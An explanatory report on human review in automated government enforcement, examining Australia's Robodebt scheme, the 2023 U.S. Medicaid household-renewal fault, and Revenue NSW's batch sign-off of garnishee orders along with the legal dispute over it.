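# Bringing human review back into automated government enforcement: when agencies do it, how long collection waits, and whether errors are caught

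## What is automated enforcement, and where can a person stand in it?

In automated enforcement, a government computer system selects people and then stops a benefit, records a debt against them, charges a penalty or collects money, with little or no action by an official. Some systems are very simple and apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as stopping a payment if recorded income exceeds a limit. Others use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new ones.

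Automated systems also differ in how much of the work the computer does. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, covers systems that make a decision outright, systems that recommend one to an official, and systems that only summarise a file or gather facts. *The new machinery of government*, a 2021 report by the Ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) on agencies there, describes the two ends of the range. In a fully automated system, the computer produces an outcome and puts it into effect without anyone acting in between. In a "human-on-top" system, a person takes the final step and treats the computer's output as advice. A human checkpoint is any step at which an official must act before the process can continue.

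*Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for the U.S. Congress, gives "Project Match" of 1977 as one of the first well-known examples of computer matching. The federal department then responsible for welfare compared the government's payroll with the welfare rolls to find federal employees who were receiving improper payments.

### Why agencies took officials out

Agencies had respectable reasons to automate enforcement. Some American programmes compare millions of records, Ortiz notes, and no benefit office could read that many files by hand. The NSW Ombudsman lists lower cost and faster decisions among the benefits, and adds that a computer does not get tired, distracted or careless. A computer also treats people with the same recorded facts in the same way, which officials in different offices will not always do, and it can leave a fuller record of its steps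 than an official could recall. A 2019 review of the Australian Public Service, which the NSW Ombudsman cites, estimated that employees spent about 40% of their time on "highly automatable tasks". Automating those tasks could free time for complicated cases.

Unpaid debt is another reason to automate. Collecting a small fine by hand may cost more than the fine brings in, so without automation the agency doesn't pursue it, and people who paid on time make up for those who didn't.

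*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report critical of the systems used by American benefit agencies, lists much the same motives: cutting programme costs, clearing backlogs, preventing fraud, standardising decisions and reducing the influence of individual workers' biases. It disputes the weight of the fraud argument, since fraud by recipients is rare and accounts for only a small part of improper spending.

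The argument from consistency holds only to the extent that the records and the code are correct. A system working from a wrong record will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts, and a mistake in the code will affect everyone whose case it handles. OPC lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. This happened with welfare debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme.

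### The chain, one step at a time

An invented case shows where an official could step in. Dana, a mother of two, receives a means-tested benefit of $600 a fortnight. Her warehouse job ended on 28 February, but because of a payroll error her former employer keeps reporting that it pays her $800 a week.

The chain starts with data matching, which means comparing records held by different bodies to find discrepancies. On 20 June the benefit agency compares its files with the tax office's and finds sixteen weeks of wages that Dana never declared. Dana doesn't know about the discrepancy and hasn't lost anything yet. At this point an official could telephone the warehouse to check the wages. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) advises Australian federal agencies to verify, where they can, information they did not collect directly from the person.

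The next step is selection, in which the system picks which discrepancies to pursue, either by a rule (any gap above $1,000, say) or by a risk score. An official who opened Dana's file might notice that all sixteen weekly payments are identical to the cent, which is odd for someone on hourly pay. Her case has not cost her anything yet, but it is a wrong flag, meaning a case that the system selects for enforcement although the person owes nothing or has done nothing wrong.

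The system then treats Dana as ineligible for the sixteen weeks, sets a debt of $4,800 and marks her benefit for cancellation. An official with the file could refuse to set the debt or to mark the benefit for cancellation. Where an Australian statute lets a computer decide, OPC tells agencies that the statute must nominate a responsible person, usually a minister or a senior official. The law then typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own, so Dana has someone to hold to account even though nobody has to review her file.

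A notice goes out to Dana on 21 June. An official could check the finding and the reasons before posting it, or ring her. The harm to her begins with this letter, although her bank balance has not changed. She worries, spends hours on the telephone, and may borrow money to pay a debt she does not owe. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe notices so vague or contradictory that recipients cannot tell what they would have to prove.

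She has thirty days to reply. If she finds her final payslip and sends it in, an official could compare it with the employer's file and close the case. For that to happen, the letter has to reach her, she has to understand it, and someone at the agency has to open what she sends. If she doesn't reply, a fully automated system can treat her silence as agreement.

Dana does not manage it before the thirty days run out on 21 July, and on 24 July the $600 does not arrive. In August the agency sends her bank a garnishee order, which requires a bank or employer to pay a debtor's money to the creditor, and the bank hands over $900. Before the order went out, an official could have held it back or asked what Dana would live on. In NSW, real orders of this kind left some people with no money in their accounts for rent or groceries. The people who complained to the NSW Ombudsman did not know that a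 machine had played any part.

The last step is the appeal. On 20 October a hearing officer reads the payslip and finds for Dana. By then she has gone without seven payments, worth $4,200. With the $900 from her bank, the agency owes her $5,100. The officer can order the agency to pay it back, but cannot undo three months of late rent. Getting this far is hard because, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, people who challenge these systems often have no lawyer and cannot tell how the computer reached its result, and hearing officers often defer to that result.

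### Three jobs that an official can have

"An official checks it" can mean several things, and the differences matter more than the presence of a person.

The official may only have to verify a fact, such as whether the warehouse paid Dana $800 in the first week of May. That question has a right answer, and the official can find it from a payslip or a phone call.

An evaluative judgement is a state of mind that the law requires of the decision-maker, such as being "satisfied" that a condition is met. For example, an official might have to be satisfied that Dana made reasonable efforts to report her income, and two careful officials could read the same file and disagree about whether she did.

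Discretion is a legal power to choose whether or how to act, and statutes usually mark it with the word "may". If an agency "may" recover an overpayment, somebody has to choose whether to recover it and, where the statute leaves room, how. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains, the decision-maker has to decide how much weight each circumstance deserves, so the facts alone are not enough to determine the choice.

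Judgement and discretion are different, though the NSW Ombudsman often uses "discretion" for both. Its report gives the example of an administrator who *must* act once satisfied of something. The administrator uses judgement to decide whether they are satisfied, but has no discretion over whether to act once they are.

These distinctions also affect how readily an agency should automate. The 2025 version of OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* states that the more human cognition a decision requires, the greater the risk in automating it. The 2026 version separates objective criteria from the exercise of judgement, and tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a law that would automate judgement or discretion.

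Checking a fact is different from considering hardship. If Dana had actually worked the sixteen weeks and forgotten to report her wages, an official would correctly verify them and the process would continue. Nobody would ask whether she could feed two children if the agency took $900 in one day, because the answer has no bearing on whether she earned the money. Only an official with some discretion over the recovery can act on her hardship.

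American law has a clear example of a duty to check that stays with the facts. The U.S. Congress, in the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, barred agencies from suspending, ending or reducing a federal benefit on the strength of a computer match until an officer or employee had independently verified the information. Where they apply, the officer has to confirm three things:

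- the amount of the income or asset;
- whether the person actually had access to it for their own use;
- the period in which they had it.

The agency also had to send the person its findings and then wait thirty days, or the programme's own notice period if that was longer. A House committee later explained, in a passage that Ortiz reproduces, that nobody should lose a benefit simply because their name came up as a "raw hit".

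A proper check of this kind would probably have protected Dana in the first version of her story, because one call to the warehouse would have exposed the error. In the second version, the officer would confirm the amount, the access and the dates, and would have no reason under the Act to ask about her rent.

The duty also has exceptions. In 1990 Congress let each agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, waive verification when the data show only a person's identity and the benefits another agency pays them, and the board has a high degree of confidence in the data. Congress also let programmes that already had a shorter notice period keep it. The Social Security Administration's staff manual, SSA (1997), sets out both the duty and the waiver. The Act does not cover matches for tax administration or some of the matches that agencies use to intercept tax refunds.

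### How much of the case the official sees

Case-by-case review gives people the largest role, because an official looks at every case before the process continues. New South Wales uses this approach for cameras that detect drivers holding mobile phones. Software discards images of drivers who appear to be doing nothing wrong, and an authorised officer looks at the rest before the state issues any penalty.

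In batch approval, one official signs off on a whole list of cases that the system has chosen. Dana's case would be one line on that list. NSW added this kind of sign-off to its garnishee process, and the NSW Ombudsman (2024) reported a finding of maladministration against the state's debt collector for its use of the system.

An agency can also refer to officials only the cases that the software cannot settle or that a rule marks as unusual. This saves a great deal of labour and may work well enough for many errors, but it catches only the errors that the designers anticipated. Dana's file would probably pass without an official seeing it, because the name and number match and the wages look normal.

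On appeal, the affected person decides whether a case gets reviewed, so officials see only the people who know that something is wrong and have the time and stamina to contest it. Officials learn little about everyone else on the list.

Whatever the arrangement, the official needs the power to override the system, or depart from what it proposes. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe three kinds of design. In the first, a person simply keeps or changes a finished result. In the second, the person decides, using the result as one aid. In the third, the person only supplies information and the computer makes the final decision. Even officials with strong override power may not use it, because people tend to accept a system's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

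### What "in time" means

An official can do any of this work before or after the agency acts. Review before action is a check by an official before the agency stops or takes money. Review after action happens once the money has been stopped or taken, either on appeal or when the agency re-examines a mass of old cases. The category depends on this timing, whatever the procedure is called. If Dana's benefit continues while she appeals, the appeal is review before action. An official's check of her file in October, three months after the payments stopped, is review after action, however careful it is.

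A review is in time if it corrects the error before the person loses money. For Dana's benefit, the deadline is 24 July, the date of the first missed payment. For her debt, it is the day in August when the bank pays out. The debt deadline comes sooner if she pays early because the letter frightened her, and later if the agency grants a collection pause, a period in which it suspends recovery, cancellation or penalties for one person or for everyone.

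This test is narrow because it leaves out the worry and the hours on the telephone in June, which no later review can undo. Its advantage is that missed payments and bank transfers have dates, which anyone with the agency's records can compare with the date of the review.

A review can come too late even if the agency later refunds the money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for more scrutiny of decisions that could seriously harm people than of decisions with short-term effects that an agency can easily reverse. Stopping a benefit looks easy to reverse in the accounts, because the agency can pay the missed amounts in a lump sum, but a later lump sum would not have helped Dana pay the rent on time in August.

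## What makes an agency bring people back?

In two large cases from the past decade, agencies changed an automated process only after outside pressure, and at very different speeds. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts using a faulty method for more than four years before the government abandoned it. In the United States in 2023, a federal regulator wrote to every state about a fault that was ending people's health coverage. Three weeks later, 30 states had reported the fault and had been ordered to address it.

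### What officials did before Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran through Centrelink, its welfare arm. Services Australia, the department's successor, dates it from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019. The programme looked for people who had declared less income than their employers had reported to the tax office. It covered income from as far back as the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

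The department had compared these records for years, and until 2015 an official investigated before it raised a debt. Richard Glenn, then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, described this older process in his report on the new one, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). Data matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and had staff investigate about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases, because it lacked the resources to investigate the rest.

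A compliance officer first asked the person for payslips. If none came, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the income for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Officers could also find innocent explanations, such as a person declaring wages from "Maccas" when the tax office had the employer under its proper name. A phone call or a search of the business register would confirm that the two were the same. The department's guidelines let an officer spread a yearly total across the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of getting the real figures.

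In July 2015 the department still had officers handle every case but changed their work. Over the next year it selected 100,000 cases for them. The officers no longer asked employers for payroll records, the step most likely to expose a wrong flag. Instead of a legal notice, they sent a letter asking the person to call within 21 days. If the person didn't call or gave an incomplete answer, the officer averaged the tax office's figure.

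The department put about 1,000 cases into a new online system in July 2016 and began the full rollout that September. The software sent the letters, averaged the income of anyone who did not answer, and issued the debt notice. The department expected about 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as its officers had investigated each year. Much of the saving came from making recipients find the evidence themselves, which could mean payslips from six years earlier. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, and Centrelink's website had told people to keep theirs for six months.

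The 2015 pilot had looked encouraging, but its low appeal rate was not much evidence of accuracy. About 70% of interventions produced a debt and only 2% of people appealed, but people could accept a wrong figure without realising it. One man in Glenn's report, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly income online because the total was correct. The system averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777 (all sums here are in Australian dollars), which later fell to zero. Officials had finished just eight of the pilot's appeals when the department wrote up the results. They had changed the decision in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations, but eight cases are too few to give an error rate.

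### How averaging creates a debt

Centrelink calculated benefits fortnight by fortnight, while the tax office normally held one total for the year. A man might earn $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose his job, and then live on benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring zero earnings each fortnight. But his employer has told the tax office that he worked there all year.

His income for the year is 13 × $1,000 = $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system therefore calculates that he apparently failed to declare 13 × $500 = $6,500 of income for the 13 fortnights he was on benefit.

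The debt itself would be smaller, because a benefit falls by only part of each dollar earned. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of income does not count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. (The real test was more complicated.) An income of $500 would reduce his benefit by $200, so over 13 fortnights he would appear to owe $2,600, although he actually owes nothing. Until early 2017 the system also added a 10% recovery fee if the person never replied, which would bring the bill to $2,860.

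The error in this example depends on the employer's dates. The system averaged income over the period of work the employer had reported, so correct dates would have put $1,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the rest. But the dates were often unreliable. An employer might report a student who worked two weeks in each holiday as working continuously from their first day of work to their last.

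Glenn describes a real case much like the invented one. Ms H left a job in November 2010, but the tax office's data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the system raised a debt of $5,874.53 relating to that job and another. Centrelink had confirmed her leaving date with the employer in December 2010 and still had the record on file. A compliance officer who reassessed her case in November 2016 overlooked the record and wrongly decided that she had worked the full year. A debt collection agency then demanded immediate payment. A second manual reassessment, in January 2017, reduced the debt to zero.

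Averaging could also work in a person's favour. Under the same simplified test, someone who was on benefit all year and failed to declare $2,600 earned in a single fortnight should lose the whole $500 for that fortnight. Averaging turns the wages into $100 a fortnight, which the test ignores, so the system finds no debt. When Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department could not say because it had done no modelling.

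### The repairs of 2017

Complaints arrived soon after the full rollout. Glenn's office received 241 about the system's debts between November 2016 and January 2017, and the total had reached 331 by the end of March, according to an answer to the Parliament of Australia. The press was also covering the scheme. Many people complained that they could not reach anyone who understood the system. The department had left the compliance helpline number out of its first letters, and many customers' records had a standard note telling staff to send callers back to their online accounts.

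The first repairs dealt with problems of this kind. On 20 January 2017, two weeks after the Ombudsman's office had recommended it, the department added the helpline number to its letters. Further changes followed from February:

- people had 28 days to respond from the day they received the letter, instead of 21 days from its date;
- the department sent the first letters by registered post and tried to telephone people who did not complete the process after two reminders;
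- people without payslips could enter figures from their bank statements;
- a compliance officer took over if the person disputed any part of the assessment;
- the department undertook to pause recovery during an internal review, unless the person wanted to keep paying.

The last two changes gave people a human check and a pause in collection only if they objected. If they didn't object, the system could still average their income and raise a debt.

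Review by an officer could greatly reduce a debt. Six of the people in Glenn's report had started with debts totalling $20,597, and after reassessment, in most cases by hand, they owed a total of $1,717. These people had complained, and Glenn used their cases as illustrations, so they do not show how wrong a typical debt was. The help could also come late. A manual reassessment cut Ms C's debt from $4,386 to $508 about two weeks after she told a minister that she had lost her job through the stress of dealing with Centrelink.

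Glenn welcomed the repairs. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had when it made each decision. That is a large qualification, because the system used averaging where information was missing. He recognised the risk of recovering too much, and suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of its debts, including those of people who had never replied. In his eight formal recommendations, he asked the department to explain averaging more clearly, to help people obtain evidence, and to evaluate the system before expanding it, but he did not ask it to stop averaging.

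Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported significant progress on those recommendations. The department had become easier to deal with, but it was still raising debts from averages.

### The legal warnings

In late 2014, before the pilot began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that averaged debts were unlawful, and the department never had the firm finalise it.

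From March 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against welfare decisions, also set aside debts calculated from average income, because a yearly average did not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. Each ruling applied only to one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level of appeal. The government did not appeal against the rulings or change its method.

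*Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), by IPAA Queensland, a professional body for public administrators, reports the inquiry's finding that officials made little effort at the outset to establish whether the scheme was legal. Some later used dishonesty and collusion to hide its illegality. The inquiry also found that institutional checks, including the Ombudsman's, were weak.

Litigation ended the practice. Deanna Amato sued after the government took her tax refund towards an averaged debt. On 19 November 2019, while her case was before the Federal Court, the department announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone and would require further evidence. Eight days later the court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand for her debt was not valid, because the averaged figures could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money.

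To make the refunds, the government had to go back over hundreds of thousands of old debts. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt raised wholly or partly by averaging. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) puts the wrongly recovered money at more than $750 million, taken from 381,000 people. The Federal Court gave matching figures when it approved the settlement in June 2021, and counted about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts claimed from some 433,000 people. The settlement provided $112 million on top of the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

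The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported on 7 July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese's statement that day, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and agreed that existing checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. By then, the government's automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments were raising separate legal problems.

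### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

Medicaid is the joint federal and state programme that pays for low-income Americans' health care. The Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn somewhat more. States run both programmes and normally check each person's eligibility once a year.

During the Covid-19 emergency, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled in Medicaid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024) that enrolment grew from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later. From 1 April 2023 states could end people's coverage again, and they began working through renewals.

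Federal rules use automation to protect people's coverage in these renewals. A state must first check reliable data it already holds, such as wage records, and renew a person's coverage without asking for anything if the data are sufficient. It sends a form only if they are not. If the form doesn't come back, the state can end the coverage for procedural reasons, without finding that the person is ineligible.

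Some state systems ran the first step on whole households instead of on each person. A mother and son might have a recorded income of 150% of the federal poverty level. In most states the limit for adults like her is 133% or lower, while the median limit for children is 255%. The state's records are enough to renew the son's coverage, so it should send a form only for his mother. The faulty systems instead sent one form for both, and if she didn't return it, both lost coverage.

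The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal regulator of the states' programmes, wrote to every state on 30 August 2023. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) told states with the fault to pause the affected procedural terminations immediately, restore coverage from the date it had ended, and fix their systems. A state that could not quickly work out which members of a household had been eligible had to restore the whole household. States had until 13 September to report, and those that failed to act risked fines and the loss of extra federal money.

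On 21 September 2023, CMS published the first results in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*. Thirty states (29 states and the District of Columbia, according to CBS News) had reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were to regain coverage. All 30 had to pause terminations for the people affected unless they could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage because of the fault. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that it had affected more than 100,000 people, according to Becker's *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled*.

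GAO later gave a lower count, finding that about 420,000 people in 28 states had lost coverage. A twenty-ninth state fixed the fault before anyone lost coverage. CMS officials said they had required pauses in 15 of the states and that everyone affected had their coverage back by January 2024. The first terminations came in April 2023, so some people may have gone months without insurance.

Staff took over some of the renewals. CMS let states choose among several temporary measures. One was to have staff check every multi-member household that had not returned its form and manually renew anyone still eligible. Staff had to do this before coverage ended, so the review came before the action. States could instead suspend renewals or extend people's coverage for up to 12 months, and CMS recognised that manual work might not be feasible for states with many cases.

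In April 2024, some states were still renewing people individually by hand while they planned to automate the task. GAO does not report how many cases staff handled or how many mistakes they made. Officials in four of the six states GAO interviewed described trouble hiring and training staff, and some said many of the workers deciding renewals had never done one before.

Repairing the software took much longer than pausing the terminations. *Minnesota's Mitigation Plan 2.0* (State of Minnesota, March 2024) still described automatic renewals by household. *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, September 2024) gave states until the end of 2026 to comply with all federal renewal rules.

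### Why one case took years and the other weeks

| | Robodebt | Medicaid renewals |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning | Late 2014: internal legal advice | Before 30 August 2023, on a date that CMS does not give |
| First change | 20 January 2017: helpline number added to letters | 30 August 2023: order to pause terminations and restore coverage |
| Effective change | 19 November 2019: no more debts on averaging alone | By 21 September 2023: 30 states required to pause or prevent wrongful terminations |
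| Time from first warning to effective change | Nearly five years | Unknown, but 22 days from the order |

The Medicaid figure makes the regulator look a little better than it should, because it counts time from the regulator's own order. GAO found that state systems had broken long-standing renewal rules without CMS noticing. Some states did not know they were breaking the rules. Illinois, for example, had programmed its system to test households because its officials had not read the federal guidance as requiring a test for each person. Outside warnings mattered in the United States too. In Texas, CMS learned of possible errors from people outside government, and then found that other system faults had ended coverage for about 100,000 eligible people.

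Even so, CMS issued an order that covered everyone the fault had harmed, including people who had not complained or did not know why their coverage had ended. None of Robodebt's early critics could do that. CMS could also back its order by taking back federal funds, but it seldom needed its formal powers. By April 2024 it had moved to take back funds from only one state, over a failure to report data.

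The pressures on Robodebt were weaker. Complaints led the department to improve its letters and make staff easier to reach, which were the problems complainants had raised. Press coverage prompted some people to check their accounts. One man who did so in January 2017 found two letters whose deadline had passed, and after an officer helped him with his figures, he turned out to owe nothing. But journalists could not order the department to stop, and officials could keep unwelcome legal advice private. The tribunal could cancel a person's debt without ending the method used to calculate it. Amato's case also concerned one person, but the government conceded in open court a flaw that affected every debt based on averaging alone.

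The power to order a pause probably explains much of the difference in speed, though two cases cannot prove it and other things also differed. The Australian government had launched Robodebt to save billions of dollars and would lose expected savings by stopping it, whereas CMS was correcting mistakes that the states had made. The Medicaid error was also easier to undo, because the states already held the data showing who was eligible, and CMS barred them from demanding new proof before restoring coverage. Officials needed fortnightly pay records to work out what a Robodebt recipient owed, and these were often years old and sometimes came from an employer that no longer existed.

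## Is signing off a list the same as deciding?

For three years, Revenue NSW, which collects taxes, fines and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales, let a computer issue garnishee orders against people with unpaid fines. In March 2019 it brought an official back into the process to approve each day's list as a batch. The list typically had thousands of names on it, and the official was not given individual cases to read. Lawyers later disagreed about whether approving the list amounted to deciding anything. The main account of the dispute is the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), a report to the state's parliament.

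### How an unpaid fine reached the bank

Creditors once had to ask a court for a garnishee order. The Fines Act 1996 gave the state's fines agency the power to issue its own orders from 1998, but only after other steps had failed. A person normally receives at least three notices, and the state then tries to restrict their driving licence or vehicle registration. If the fine is still unpaid, Revenue NSW can order a bank to pay it from the person's account. The agency gives no specific warning of the order, so most people find out when they notice money is missing.

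The agency made 6,905 of these orders in the financial year 2010–11. Around 2013 it began sending them to banks electronically, and in January 2016 it automated the decision to issue them to Australia's four largest banks. In 2017–18 it made 1,517,748 orders, about 220 times as many as seven years earlier.

The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes the system's two main parts in a statement of facts prepared with Revenue NSW. A database holds each person's details and debts. A rule engine applies more than 130 rules to the records every day and selects the next action against each person. A person could be subject to a bank order only if they owed at least A$20, were between 18 and 70, and had not contacted the agency or paid anything in the previous 14 days. Every night the agency sent the banks a file of names, birth dates, addresses and amounts. The banks looked for matching accounts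 and transferred the money.

Revenue NSW often didn't know where a person banked, so it sent orders to one bank after another. The number of orders is therefore a poor guide to how many people lost money. In 2018–19, the agency made more than 1.6 million orders against about 237,500 people. According to *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, only 32,000 of those orders succeeded. They took money from 28,000 people, and recovered $498 on average from an average debt of $2,088.

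Johnston gave these figures while rejecting press comparisons with Robodebt. He argued that the people on Revenue NSW's list owed the money, whereas Centrelink had invented debts through faulty calculations. He was right about that difference, although banks sometimes took money from the wrong person because two customers had the same full name. Many complaints to the Ombudsman came from people who did not dispute the fine but had discovered at a supermarket till that they couldn't pay for groceries, or couldn't buy a bus ticket home. Checking the debts would not have helped most of these people, who needed the agency to leave them enough to live on.

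### One official and 7,386 names

In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on whether it could automate the orders. The agency did not get any. Three months later it added a sign-off and, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, told the Ombudsman that its changes had dealt with any legal concerns.

The sign-off worked as follows:

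1. The rule engine selected people for that day's orders, exactly as before.
2. The software produced one summary report for the whole list, with a spreadsheet of the underlying data attached.
3. The report showed 27 traffic lights. Eleven covered conditions that everyone on the list had to meet, such as being over 18. Sixteen covered conditions that should keep a person off it, such as being dead, bankrupt or in custody.
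4. If every light was green, the official approved the list and the orders went to the banks.
5. If a light was red, the official removed the affected person for a manual review and then approved the rest.

The lights repeated tests that the rule engine had already applied when selecting the names, so they should always have been green. The NSW Ombudsman found that they almost always were. A red light could appear only if the rules contained a programming mistake or the report's tests differed slightly from the engine's.

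The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people and had one red light, which was for a company. The agency could pursue the company with a garnishee order, but not through the automatic file. Staff took the company off the list and passed it to a team that could consider issuing an order by hand.

This sort of test is useful because a second set of rules might catch a coding error that could otherwise send thousands of bad orders to the banks overnight. But the lights could not reveal a case in which the rules worked as intended and the result was still harsh. Suppose a 45-year-old man has $700 in the bank and rent due the next morning. His lights are all green because he is alive, solvent and not in prison. The official does not know about the $700 and may not know which bank holds it. Reading the files would not have revealed everyone's balance either, and reading all 7,386 at one minute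 each would take more than 120 hours.

### The words "only if satisfied"

The legal problem came from three provisions of the Fines Act:

- Under section 71, the agency's civil enforcement "is to be taken" once a person has failed to pay and licence restrictions have failed or are unavailable.
- Under section 73(1), the agency "may" make a garnishee order. It can also seize property or register a charge on land.
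- Under section 73(2), it may make a garnishee order "only if satisfied" that section 71 authorises enforcement.

Section 73(2) requires an evaluative judgement, though a very simple one. In the cases Revenue NSW automated, the official had to be satisfied that the fine was unpaid and that at least 21 days had passed since the agency asked for licence restrictions. A computer can compare dates more reliably than a person can, but Parliament made the power depend on the head of the agency, or an official acting for them, being satisfied about the dates, and not on the dates alone.

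In an October 2020 opinion for the Ombudsman, the barristers James Emmett and Myles Pulsford explained that the power to make the order does not exist unless someone has formed the view. Nobody formed it under the fully automated system, so the orders were unlawful even when every date was correct. They noted that Parliament could solve this by amending the Act so that the power depended on the facts themselves.

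The March 2019 sign-off put a person with legal authority into the process, but the barristers could not tell whether that person formed the necessary view. The traffic light closest to the legal test was labelled "Period for Issue after EN" and showed that 21 days had passed. The barristers did not know whether these were the 21 days in the Act, or whether the official approving the list knew.

They accepted that an official could consider many people together on a list, and could even decide that some facts about them made no difference. For example, an official might decide to make an order however old or poor the person was, and would then not need to look up anyone's age or finances. In their view, this could be lawful because the official had thought about hardship and decided to disregard it. It would be unlawful for an official to approve the orders simply because the lights were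 green, without thinking about the decision.

Revenue NSW changed the summary report in May 2021. It added five lights, for these conditions:

- seizing property was not the preferred action;
- a charge on land was not the preferred action;
- the person had no application for a payment plan waiting;
- the person had no application waiting to work off the fine through approved activities;
- there was no basis to consider writing off the debt.

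It also added a statement that everyone on the list met the conditions in section 71, without explaining what those conditions were.

The agency made further changes in February and March 2022, on the advice of the state's Crown Solicitor's Office. The report now explained in words what each green light meant. It also included a statement that the official was satisfied as section 73(2) required, which the official had to confirm by ticking a box. The new version went into use when the system restarted on 28 May 2022.

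### Where the lawyers disagreed

Emmett reviewed the new version with another barrister, Erin O'Connor Jardine, and in May 2023 they advised the Ombudsman that it still did not comply with the Act. Revenue NSW then sought advice from the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, one of the government's senior legal advisers. He and the barrister Zelie Heger concluded in August 2023 that it did comply.

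Both sides agreed that an official had to do some real thinking and could not just give effect to the computer's output, and that the official could do this for a batch of people. They disagreed about how much the official had to consider.

| Question | The Ombudsman's counsel | The Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency take enforcement action once the conditions are met? | Probably not, although they had "real doubt" | Yes |
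| Must the official consider seizing property or charging land instead? | Yes | No, but the official may |
| Can the official approve an order without reading the person's file? | Only after considering what sort of information it might hold, and reasonably concluding that it would not matter | Yes, with a small risk of unfairness if the file holds something the official had to consider |
| Does the ticked box show that the official made a decision? | No, because it rests on the computer's output | Yes, unless a challenger proves otherwise |

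The disagreement over whether enforcement was compulsory was about the meaning of the words "is to be taken". Emmett had at first read them as an order that let the official choose only the type of enforcement. After reading a 2021 judgment by the state's Court of Appeal on similar words in a different Act, he preferred the view that the agency should normally enforce a fine but could decide not to. The Solicitor General thought the judgment was of little help because the two Acts had different contexts. Both sides acknowledged that there were reasonable arguments for either reading.

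If the official can decline to enforce, the sign-off has to address whether to enforce, as well as confirm that the conditions for enforcement are met.

Revenue NSW also has separate powers to be lenient, such as by allowing more time to pay or writing off a debt. The Solicitor General advised that the agency should consider any pending application for such help before making an order, but did not have to consider writing off a debt unless someone asked. People who needed help but had not applied for it therefore had less protection.

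The Solicitor General reasoned partly that Parliament was unlikely to have required a detailed look at each person's options when the agency had so many decisions to make. The NSW Ombudsman accepted most of the advice but warned that this reasoning could be circular. The agency made so many decisions only because it had automated them, and nobody could have produced anything like 1.5 million orders a year with the technology of 1996. When the minister introduced the law, she talked about suspending licences and seizing property, and nobody in the debate mentioned garnishee orders. Parliament had also let the head of the agency delegate the power to other public servants, so many officials could have considered cases one by one.

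The Ombudsman's objection seems right, because present volumes cannot show what Parliament expected in 1996. It does not settle the whole dispute, since the words "is to be taken" still support the Solicitor General's reading. The Solicitor General found no limit in the Act on the size of a batch, but he recognised a risk that a court might think it artificial to suggest that one person could consider thousands of people at once.

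A ticked box is also weak evidence of how much thought went into a decision, though it makes the decision easier for the agency to defend. The Solicitor General thought a ticked box would be enough for a court to infer that the official had read and understood the report. Anyone challenging an order would have to prove otherwise, which would be very hard for someone outside the agency. But he accepted that an official might tick the box without reading anything, and that the resulting decision could be invalid.

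### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, published his findings on 30 April 2024. He divided the system's history into periods:

- From January 2016 to March 2019, when no official approved the orders, Revenue NSW's use of the system was contrary to law.
- From March 2019 to March 2022, it was "wrong", a category that covers bad administration even where it is not unlawful. The summary report had not given officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions, or properly recorded how they made them.
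- From March 2022, he made no adverse finding. He considered it reasonable for Revenue NSW to rely on the Solicitor General's advice that the version in use since May 2022 complied with the Act.

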